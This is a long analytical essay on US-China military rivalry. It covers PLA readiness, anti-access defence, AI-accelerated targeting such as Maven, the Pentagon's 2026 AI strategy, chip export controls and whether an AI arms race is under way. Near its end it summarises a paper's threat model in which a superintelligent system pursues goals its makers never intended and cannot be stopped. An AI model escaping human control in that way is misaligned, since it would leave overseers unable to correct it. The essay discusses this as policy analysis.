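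Regulations require PLA soldiers to spend up to 40 percent of their time on political education, and party officials judge candidates for promotion partly by their politics. Heath also points out that Chinese leaders have not prepared the public for war, as Vladimir Putin did before invading Ukraine and George W. Bush did before invading Iraq. He found no unclassified Chinese study of how to defeat US forces or occupy Taiwan. Another RAND report from the same month found that the PLA struggles to attract graduates of China's best universities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*. Heath (2026) repeated his case a year later in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*.

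The missing studies are weak evidence, because Heath concedes that a classified plan probably exists. In *RAND questions China’s combat readiness but ignores 2020 Ladakh crisis*, Dey (2025) objects that Heath leaves out the confrontation in which Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on their disputed border. Dey thinks China is building up its forces to extend its territory. Tirk also thinks the PLA is meant to fight.

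The strongest evidence against Heath is that China has invested in equipment and bases that make poor propaganda but would be very useful in a war over Taiwan. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes civilian ferries modified to launch armoured vehicles into the sea, bridges for unloading ships where there is no port, and dozens of hardened air bases. The PLA has also practised with such equipment. In a June 2026 analysis on CIMSEC's *Tactics and Warfighting* page, Jason Wang and three colleagues used satellite images and ship-tracking data to study an August 2025 exercise. They concluded that the PLA was rehearsing how to move, supply and conceal a large landing campaign at several places at once.

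Heath's comparison of political and war-fighting armies puts China on the political side for personnel, command, training, research and operations, but on both sides for armaments. His account explains well why the PLA is less effective than its budget would suggest, but it does not show that the party would keep the PLA out of a war. If Chinese leaders came to think that losing Taiwan for good would threaten their rule, an army that exists to protect the party would have a reason to attack. Heath thinks this unlikely, since the party has thrived for more than 70 years without the island. But Taiwan never formally declared independence in those years, so they are a limited guide to what the party would do if Taiwan did.

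### What Chinese leaders know about these weaknesses

The PLA's weaknesses can deter China only if its leaders know about them and expect them to matter. China's leaders know about many of them. Xi has used the phrase "peace disease", and the PLA's newspaper has used it repeatedly since 2018, according to the Taiwanese news report *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋* (吳, 2026). Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, said in 2006 that the PLA's level of modernisation was "incompatible" with the demands of modern war. These statements fit the American intelligence judgement that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure in an invasion.

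But false training records mislead Xi as well as foreign analysts, and the purges give officers another reason to tell him what he wants to hear. He may wrongly believe the problems have been solved. Heath mentions that outside experts overrated Russia's army before 2022. That army's weaknesses helped Ukraine survive, but they did not prevent the invasion.

It is also unclear how long the weaknesses will last. Heath notes that the PLA took more than a decade to begin the joint reforms that Hu had ordered, so China, too, has been slow to change how its forces work together. Dual command may well last as long as the party values control over speed. Finding submarines and tracking moving targets are more technical problems, which China can work on with better sensors and software, including AI.

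Jones and colleagues want the United States to exploit the undersea gap by building cheap uncrewed underwater vehicles more quickly. Procurement is again a problem, given the Navy's delays with Orca. By the time such vehicles arrive in large numbers, the Chinese navy may be better at finding them.

### Whether China's neighbours could hold it off

In *Balancing China* (2017), a short version of an academic article, the political scientist Beckley argues that geography and technology favour the defender in East Asia. He says China's neighbours have bought anti-access weapons much like China's own, which could stop China from controlling the sea and air near those countries.

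The argument depends largely on cost. To take and hold an island, China would have to send ships and aircraft within range of defenders who can fire guided missiles from trucks, small boats and submarines. Beckley estimated that these simple launchers cost, on average, a fiftieth as much as the Chinese forces they could credibly threaten to destroy. Chinese ships and planes would also have to keep returning to the mainland to refuel and reload, while the defenders fought from nearby bases. Beckley thought that China could keep only about a dozen vessels and a few dozen warplanes in action in the southern part of the South China Sea, over 1,000 miles from the Chinese coast.

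He found the strongest defences in Japan, which planned a line of missile launchers along the islands between its mainland and Taiwan. Vietnam could hit ships and aircraft within about 200 miles of its coast. In 2017 China had less than 30 percent of Asia's naval tonnage. The United States and imperial Japan, the two countries that have dominated their nearby seas in modern times, had 80 to 99 percent of the tonnage in their regions.

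Taiwan is the main exception, so Beckley's argument is weakest where a war is most likely. He conceded that a surprise attack by China could ground the island's air force and sink its large warships within hours. He still thought China probably could not conquer Taiwan, even if the United States stayed out, because China lacked the means to carry out a landing or sustain a serious blockade. He also considered the waters near the Philippines exposed, because the country had spent its small military budget on internal security.

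In *Article Review 101*, Li (2018), a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, objects that Beckley counts weapons without asking whether they would work together. A truck with an anti-ship missile needs radar and a command post to tell it where the ships are, and China could destroy those and leave many of the launchers unable to find targets. Li adds that the cost comparison does not apply well to Taiwan or the East China Sea, where many Chinese aircraft can fight from bases at home without mid-air refuelling. Jones and colleagues make much the same criticism of the PLA as Li's point about targeting. A military can own good missiles and still be bad at finding targets for them, and some of China's neighbours probably have that problem too.

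Events since 2017 have partly contradicted Beckley. He expected a slowing economy and an ageing population to limit Chinese military spending, and said China would be lucky to maintain it, but the announced budget rose by 7 percent in 2026. The Chinese navy now has more than 400 ships, and Shugart reports a rapid expansion of the missile forces. These missiles threaten the defenders' airfields, ports and radars, so the larger ships and aircraft of Taiwan and Japan would be less likely to survive the first days of a war.

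His judgement about landings also needs revising. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to become able to soon, and that its most important problem is a shortage of landing ships. Shugart replies that Blair leaves out the civilian ferries. He argues that China may already have a credible path to a successful invasion, though he does not claim that one would succeed. *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (Culver, Czin and Hass, 2026) likewise describes the PLA as technologically advanced and highly lethal.

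Beckley's central point still holds, because a ferry is at least as easy to sink as a warship. More Chinese ships make a larger landing possible, but they also give the defenders more targets. Some of the gaps have also narrowed. The US missile launchers that reached the Philippines in 2024 are close to what Beckley had recommended. The defence now depends more on small launchers that can fire and move before China hits them. If the PLA learns to strike moving targets quickly, perhaps with AI, it will remove much of the advantage Beckley described.

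### Growth, distance and overstretch

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney agrees with Flournoy that American military primacy in the region is over, but blames strategy more than procurement. It argues in *Averting Crisis* (2019) that Washington tried to do too much in too many places. American security commitments had spread to 69 countries, and nearly two decades of war in the Middle East had worn out equipment and left troops without training for a war against a major power. By 2017, only a third of the Army's combat brigades were ready to deploy, and 53 percent of Navy and Marine Corps aircraft were unfit to fly.

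On this account, US modernisation has been slow partly because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took money and attention that could have gone into new fighters and other advanced weapons, and because Congress capped the defence budget from 2011 and often passed it late. The Pentagon put off so many programmes that it later had to pay for them all at once. A faster buying process would not have helped much if the money was going to the wars. The United States is still tempted to fight elsewhere, as Ma was writing of a "current U.S. war against Iran" in November 2026.

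But overstretch cannot explain everything. The Navy began the Constellation frigate after the largest deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan had ended, and still fell behind schedule. The Army's pistol specifications had nothing to do with how many countries the United States had promised to defend. Late budgets also appear in both accounts, as a cause of overstretch in one and of slow procurement in the other.

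Advocates of military restraint make a more basic objection. In a 2015 study for the Carnegie Endowment, the China specialist Michael Swaine wrote that virtually all US officials thought order in Asia depended on American "military predominance", a clear ability to defeat any potential rival. He wrote that China, by contrast, seemed to believe a genuine balance of power would serve it better. Swaine, who later joined a think tank that favours restraint, thought Washington should accept such a balance.

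One argument is that the United States would have lost its predominance near China even without making any mistakes. American carriers were safe near Taiwan in 1996 because China was too poor to threaten them. China has since become the world's largest shipbuilder, and it needs to reach only a few hundred miles from its own coast, while American forces have to cross an ocean. Beckley's cost comparison also works against the United States, because if cheap missiles can keep the Chinese navy away from Japan, they can also keep the American navy away from China. Beckley accepted this, and recommended that Washington stop trying to command the seas of East Asia and instead help China's neighbours deny them to China.

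The pattern of Chinese strength fits this explanation fairly well. Jones and colleagues find the PLA most dangerous inside the first island chain and much weaker in distant seas. If slow American procurement were the main cause, the United States might have lost ground more evenly. But China also chose to concentrate on weapons for use near home, so the pattern does not show how much of the shift faster procurement could have prevented. Nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

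Given China's growth and the distance US forces must cross, no reform of the Pentagon will restore the freedom that US carriers had in 1996. Stopping a landing on Taiwan is a smaller task and might be possible without controlling the surrounding sea and air. But it would take large numbers of missiles, mines and uncrewed vessels, many of which the Pentagon would have to buy through the system that Flournoy and Brose criticise.

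## The case for outpacing China in military AI

The United States cannot quickly build enough ships and missiles to outnumber China near Taiwan. Those who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster think AI could help it get more out of the forces it already has. They argue that the side that finds and strikes targets faster can win with fewer weapons, that American companies still lead in AI, and that the Pentagon will waste this lead if it does not use it before the PLA catches up. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, has said the Pentagon historically deployed too little AI.

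### How AI shortens the kill chain

American forces divide the kill chain into six steps. The best-documented AI system for speeding up these steps is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Most of the details below come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

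1. **Find.** An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Image-recognition software makes the first pass and draws yellow boxes around possible targets.
2. **Fix**, which means locate and identify. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.
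3. **Track.** Software follows a moving object and combines reports from several sensors.
4. **Choose a weapon.** Maven ranks the aircraft or launchers that could make the strike, using distance, fuel and time to target.
5. **Engage.** The user sends the order from the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says this process used to involve eight or nine separate systems.
6. **Assess.** The user watches the result through the same sensors and can order another strike.

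AI also reduces the number of people needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people at an Army headquarters using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But nobody was jamming the Army's networks or firing missiles at its headquarters, as China would in a war.

Military AI is better at recognising objects than at interpreting what they are doing. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). AI may therefore identify a Chinese landing ship in seconds but be little help in judging whether it is on exercise or heading for Taiwan.

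### How speed could make up for numbers

A ship moving at 20 knots could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of its last known position after an hour, an area of about 1,260 square nautical miles. Cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes makes the area 36 times smaller, or about 35 square nautical miles, so a missile is much more likely to find the ship and the attacker needs fewer missiles for each hit. A slow kill chain may be useless against a truck that fires and drives away within 15 minutes.

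A faster chain also handles more targets. A headquarters that can work on ten targets at once can order 120 strikes a day if each target takes two hours, and 720 if each takes 20 minutes. This would matter in the Taiwan Strait, where a ship travelling at 15 knots could cross the narrowest part in about five hours.

These gains have limits. AI does not make a missile fly faster, so at long range the flight may take longer than all the other steps combined. A headquarters that can order 720 strikes a day still needs the weapons to carry them out. Faster targeting would also help China find American ships and Taiwan's mobile launchers, which advocates of speed see as a reason to hurry.

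### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. He directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, which he said meant redesigning its methods as if today's AI had existed when people first devised them. The memo begins with seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

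- Swarm Forge brings together elite units and technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help with everything from planning a campaign to completing a kill chain.
- Ender's Foundry builds better combat simulations.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
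- Project Grant concerns deterrence. Its description, which promises "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", is too vague to show what it will produce.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents applies AI agents to office work.

Each project has a single leader, reports monthly, and had six months to give its first demonstration. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast the projects deploy their systems and how much time the systems save in operations. He also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

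Hegseth listed testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules as "blockers" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. In the memo's most controversial sentence, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its designers intend, but officials also use it to mean agreement between offices, and the memo does not define it. Either way, Hegseth accepts more mistakes in order to move faster.

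### What the Pentagon has delivered

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the intended users, though the figure does not show how much they use it or whether it has improved their work. The Pentagon was already planning in January to put Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, on its networks, but Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT did not join Google's Gemini on the portal until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

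Progress on the fighting side is harder to see. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool in development and continuing concern about how to govern such agents. There is little public evidence that Swarm Forge, Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal or Project Grant has given the forces anything they can use. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first operating capability by 1 October 2027 and needs new legislation to become a full command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

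Maven has advanced further, but it is nine years old. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, decided to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related system for directing fire. Both are meant to help link every service's sensors and weapons. But government auditors found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that larger effort, according to CSIS.

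One part of the strategy, Hegseth's order that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", probably slowed adoption. Anthropic, whose Claude model supplied Maven's language functions on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Michael admitted that the department had depended on one AI supplier and could not easily start using others. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks.

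### What the PLA is trying to buy

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element in war, and "intelligentised" warfare means using AI to turn large amounts of data into faster decisions and more precise strikes. In July 2026 Xi told the armed forces to use more unmanned technology and to "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

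The most detailed evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few dealt with checking the damage after a strike. Many seem aimed at American strengths. The PLA wanted software to follow ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, pick out submarines from sonar recordings, and work out the orbits of satellites. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

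Other requests were for decision-support systems that would predict political events from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues think such systems appeal to the PLA partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement.

Many contracts were small and gave companies only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply. This is some of the best evidence that China can buy certain technology quickly. But the requests show only what the PLA wanted, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them. They found no requests for major weapons, and the dataset excludes classified purchases. Newcomers face barriers in China too, since many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. CSET also examined 2,857 AI contract awards from the same period and found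 that eleven of the fifteen leading winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties.

More recent records show interest in China's best commercial models. A July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek's model for a cyber training ground and asked for help with "intelligent attack", according to a congressional investigation described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The investigators did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used the model. China also displayed underwater and aerial drones and pilotless combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025. The parade showed that the hardware exists, but its software may be much less advanced. Three months later, the Pentagon still considered the PLA's AI-enabled warfare experimental.

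### Doubts within the PLA

The PLA's newspaper insists that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles and counted those that said a human must have the final authority over AI-enabled operations. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, or 3.4 times as many. But the newspaper's AI coverage grew 2.6 times over the same period, so most of the increase seems to come from more coverage of AI in general.

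A typical argument in the newspaper is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. The Central Military Commission owns the newspaper, so this is official policy and may not be what officers privately think. Lim sees a contradiction between the policy and Xi's purges, which have removed the experienced commanders who are supposed to supervise the machines. If Xi trusts his remaining officers less, he may rely more on software.

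Chinese defence experts have also complained in journals that the PLA lacks good data and cannot test AI well enough to know when to trust it. Hegseth's memo lists two decades of combat data among America's advantages. The PLA's data come mostly from peacetime, and some may be scripted or falsified. A model trained on such data could learn how units are supposed to behave and badly mispredict how they would fight.

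These problems weaken the claim that China is about to overtake the United States. There is still a case for speed, because the PLA most needs AI to find ships and submarines, and it can collect sonar recordings and satellite images of ships in peacetime.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

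Officials have confirmed that AI contributed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said it could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, though he did not name the systems. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence on threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

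Claims about how much AI mattered overall have less support. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes also depends on the aircraft and missiles available and on how many targets planners identified before the war. After three weeks, with the same software, the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said people would remember the war as the first large operation "really driven" by AI (Small Wars Journal, *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, and both Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor (2026) asked.

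The strikes did not end the war either. By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

This objection is weaker in the case of Taiwan. Destroying 13,000 targets did not make Iran give in, but an invasion fleet that loses enough ships cannot land an army, whatever its government decides. But Iran was far less able than China is to attack the satellites and networks that supply Maven with data. The war shows that the software can help an attacker that already has the advantage keep up a high rate of strikes, but it provides little evidence about whether the software would keep working against the PLA.

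The worst known failure came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The building had once been part of a military site, so the error may have begun in a database nobody had updated. People made such mistakes before AI, but faster targeting leaves them less time to notice. Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven lets the process move faster than humans can check its steps.

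Central Command has since tightened its procedures and is also using AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. That is plausible, since software could compare a target list with recent images more often than people can. But there is little evidence so far that AI makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found none in its early use in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI targeting.

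### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test of drones against an enemy that can jam them. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a small drone and its pilot during the final approach, so some Ukrainian drones carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. This makes them harder to stop, but they are not autonomous weapons, because a person still selects the target. Manufacturers advertise drones that can find targets by themselves, but there is much less public evidence that units regularly use them that way.

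Ukraine also uses software called Delta to combine reports from drones and other sources on a shared map. Its forces and suppliers improve their equipment quickly because they see daily what fails. Hegseth wants to copy this model, but a peacetime military gets much less of this feedback. Most of the drones also fly short distances over land, so their success is weak evidence about how well machines would perform after crossing hundreds of miles of ocean.

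Not everyone in Ukraine is confident in the technology, despite the country's experience with it. A Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

### Chip export controls

The United States can stay ahead by adopting AI faster or by slowing China down. Training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. McFaul and Bresnick argued for strong limits in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026, when Congress was considering new restrictions. The PLA has requested chips from Nvidia and AMD, as well as models that Chinese companies trained on American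 hardware.

Chip export controls have made it harder for the PLA to get American chips but have not stopped it. WireScreen, a data company, found failed tenders and shortages in Chinese procurement records, but also 177 records mentioning Nvidia's A100, a chip banned in 2022. Buyers used shell companies and other intermediaries, and sometimes the chips were inside servers labelled as Chinese. Billman's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites a Washington think tank's estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024.

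Nvidia replies that an advanced AI system needs at least 100,000 chips, far more than the PLA's records show (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*). That is a good answer to the worry that the PLA will train its own leading model. But the PLA can instead take a model that a Chinese company has already trained and run it on a few servers, and software that recognises ships needs even less computing power.

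China's military can also gain from American AI without the chips. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems. Export controls therefore seem much more useful for limiting how good China's best models become and how many copies it can run than for denying the PLA a particular targeting tool.

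Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. In late 2025 President Trump reversed course and allowed Nvidia to seek licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the A100. An earlier policy brief from CSET warned that a complete embargo could also damage American interests, and recommended narrower controls and better intelligence on buyers. At best the controls delay China, and the Pentagon benefits only if it uses that time to field better systems.

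### Whether speed produces unreliable weapons

The main objection to the strategy is that systems rushed past testing will fail when commanders need them. Software failures and unreliable hardware had already held back Replicator, and Hegseth halved the testing office before he listed testing rules as obstacles. Supporters of faster procurement, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), warn that reform will fail if it undermines the tests that show whether new weapons work.

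Hegseth's answer is "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He would rather waste money on some products that fail than send troops to fight with equipment years out of date. The strategy also replaces some formal testing with constant trials in the field, where users report problems within days and developers send out fixes. Cooper says humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

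This argument has some merit, because commercial AI models improve so quickly that a two-year test may end with the approval of an obsolete product. But the memo's board cannot waive requirements set by law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for programme managers, points out that the 2026 defence act contains binding rules that they must follow alongside Hegseth's deadlines.

But an acquisition risk becomes an operational one if a weapon fails in battle because nobody tested it properly. Field trials are also better at finding some faults than others. A user will notice when the software draws a yellow box around a bus, but will probably not notice a missile launcher it missed. Trials will not reveal how a system copes with decoys and jamming that China has kept secret for a war.

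The quality of human review depends on how much time reviewers have. If a team of 20, the size used in the Army's exercises, worked twelve-hour shifts and handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. Real headquarters have more staff and examine many targets in advance, but they also have other work to do. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, since without checking, a military cannot know whether its tools are helping.

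The case for speed is strongest for software that people can check and developers can correct within days, such as a program that sorts satellite images. It is weakest for a weapon that must pick its own target after losing contact with its operator. Yet the Pentagon wants such weapons around Taiwan because China would try to jam communications there.

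## The case that an AI arms race can be avoided

Hegseth's readiness to accept "imperfect alignment" is easiest to defend if the United States is in a race that it could lose. Several scholars think that there is no such race, or that both countries could still stay out of one. Some of the confusion comes from giving one name to three competitions. The Pentagon and the PLA are competing to field military AI. American and Chinese companies are competing to build the best commercial models. Some people, most of them in the United States, also describe a contest to be first to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has officially called all AI "Super Intelligence", so the phrase alone does not reveal which competition an official has in mind.)

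### Which of the three is an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Wallace thought states normally raise military spending by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation. Under his definition, two rivals of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race when both raise spending by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for abnormally fast growth. The usual examples are the British and German battleship programmes before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear build-ups.

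The commercial competition fails this test most clearly, since companies are not armed forces and most of their AI spending has nothing to do with weapons. Both countries can also gain from it. It could still change the balance of power in the long run. Scharre points out that in 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe had 62 percent and China had 6 percent. He expects civilian uses of AI to matter more over time than military ones. If he is right, a country could lose a great deal by falling behind commercially, even if it was never in an arms race.

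The contest for superintelligence does not fit Wallace's definition either, because companies are doing most of the work and nobody has such a system to deploy. That could change if governments took a larger role. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The military competition is the hardest to classify. The United States and China are rivals of roughly comparable strength, and each plans its forces with the other in mind. Scharre objects that neither spends enough on AI for the competition to count as an arms race.

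### Scharre's contest of adoption

Bloomberg Government found that AI research made up about $5 billion of the Pentagon's 2020 budget of more than $700 billion, or 0.7 percent. In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that the share was about 1 percent, which he said was "not an arms race" and "not even a priority."

He calls the military competition a contest of adoption, won by whoever learns to use the technology well. He puts the gap between leading American and Chinese laboratories at six to twelve months, and thinks the US military is at least five years behind the laboratories, perhaps ten. If American laboratories led by one year, and the Pentagon took five years to field their technology while the PLA took three to field China's, the PLA's systems would be four years behind the American laboratories but one year ahead of the Pentagon's.

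One can deny that there is an AI arms race and still want the United States to win the competition. Scharre (2026), for example, wrote in March that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster, and that the obstacles are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, not ethics policies.

His argument depends on adoption staying slow. A lead of six to twelve months would be worth having if Hegseth met his 30-day target for new commercial models, but so far he has not. Grok took at least seven months to go from a plan to being available on the portal, which would use up most of such a lead, and a chat assistant is much easier to field than a weapon.

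### Checking the 1 percent

The administration's request for 2027 makes Scharre's figure look out of date. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) contains these items:

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | Share of the $1,450 billion total |
|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks, total | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| – AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.2% |
| – everything else under that heading | 12.5 | 0.9% |
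| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 3.7% |

AI and command networks therefore make up about 4 percent. Adding the drones brings the share to almost 8 percent, but that overstates AI's share because people steer many drones by remote control. The $46 billion would pay for government-owned data centres, computing sites near the regional commands, and computers in containers for use in the field. The Pentagon intends to spend the money over several years, so counting it all in 2027 also overstates the annual rate.

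Congress has not approved most of this money. The $46 billion and most of the drone money are part of a $350 billion package that needs a separate law, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Mesa (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, that the House had adopted a plan with only $60 billion for defence and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections. If the package fails, AI and command networks will get at most $12.5 billion, about 1.1 percent of the regular $1,100 billion budget, a share very close to Scharre's figure.

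The drone request shows the same gap between plans and money. The autonomous warfare group that took over Replicator received $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it in 2027, more than 240 times as much, but put only $1 billion of that in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would provide an extra $3 billion, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*, which is far below the request but still 13 times the group's 2026 funding.

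Wallace's test concerns military spending as a whole. The full request is 44 percent above 2026, before adjusting for inflation, which would put the United States well over his threshold. The increase would be 9 percent if Congress passed only the regular budget, and 15 percent with the House's $60 billion. Some of the growth, such as almost $30 billion for run-down barracks and other buildings, has little to do with China. China's announced increase of 7 percent is below Wallace's threshold, though the true figure may be higher. Nobody outside China knows how much the PLA spends on AI. So Scharre's conclusion probably still holds under Wallace's definition, but by a much smaller margin than when he first reached it.

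Funding does not lead directly to adoption, which supports Scharre's argument. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the slow use of the one-time defence money Congress approved in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

Scharre thinks the competition can be dangerous even without an arms race. He worries that commanders who believe they are in a race will field systems before testing them properly. His example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 a crash involving that condition killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which suggests that militaries can rush testing without a race, but believing they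 are in one gives them another reason to do so.

### A story that could make itself true

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, examines the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The PLA's purchases of targeting software do not refute him, because they are part of a different competition from the one for superintelligence.

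He also fears the story could become true. American officials who believe it may restrict China's access to chips, loosen rules on their own companies and speak openly of dominance. Chinese leaders who had cared more about using AI in factories could then decide that they must not let the United States get there first. Once they start a crash programme, the Americans will take it as proof that they were right.

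Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, build on this argument. They see three dangers in racing:

1. The United States could lose.
2. The race could start a war. Each side might hand more decisions to machines, misjudge the other's strength, or attack before the other gained a decisive lead. Taiwan makes this worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.
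3. The winner could lose control of what it had built. If a superintelligent system pursued goals its makers never intended, they might be unable to stop it, and the result could be human extinction.

Rendall and colleagues base their view that China is not yet racing mostly on the absence of signs that it is. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or behave in public as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as though it were in a race either, since it has loosened its own chip controls. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which they compare to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. They allow that some of the people spreading the story of a race probably believe it.

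China's public behaviour is limited evidence of its intentions, since a government planning a surprise would not announce it. The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret. However, a crash AI programme would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China has had trouble getting. China's public stance may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

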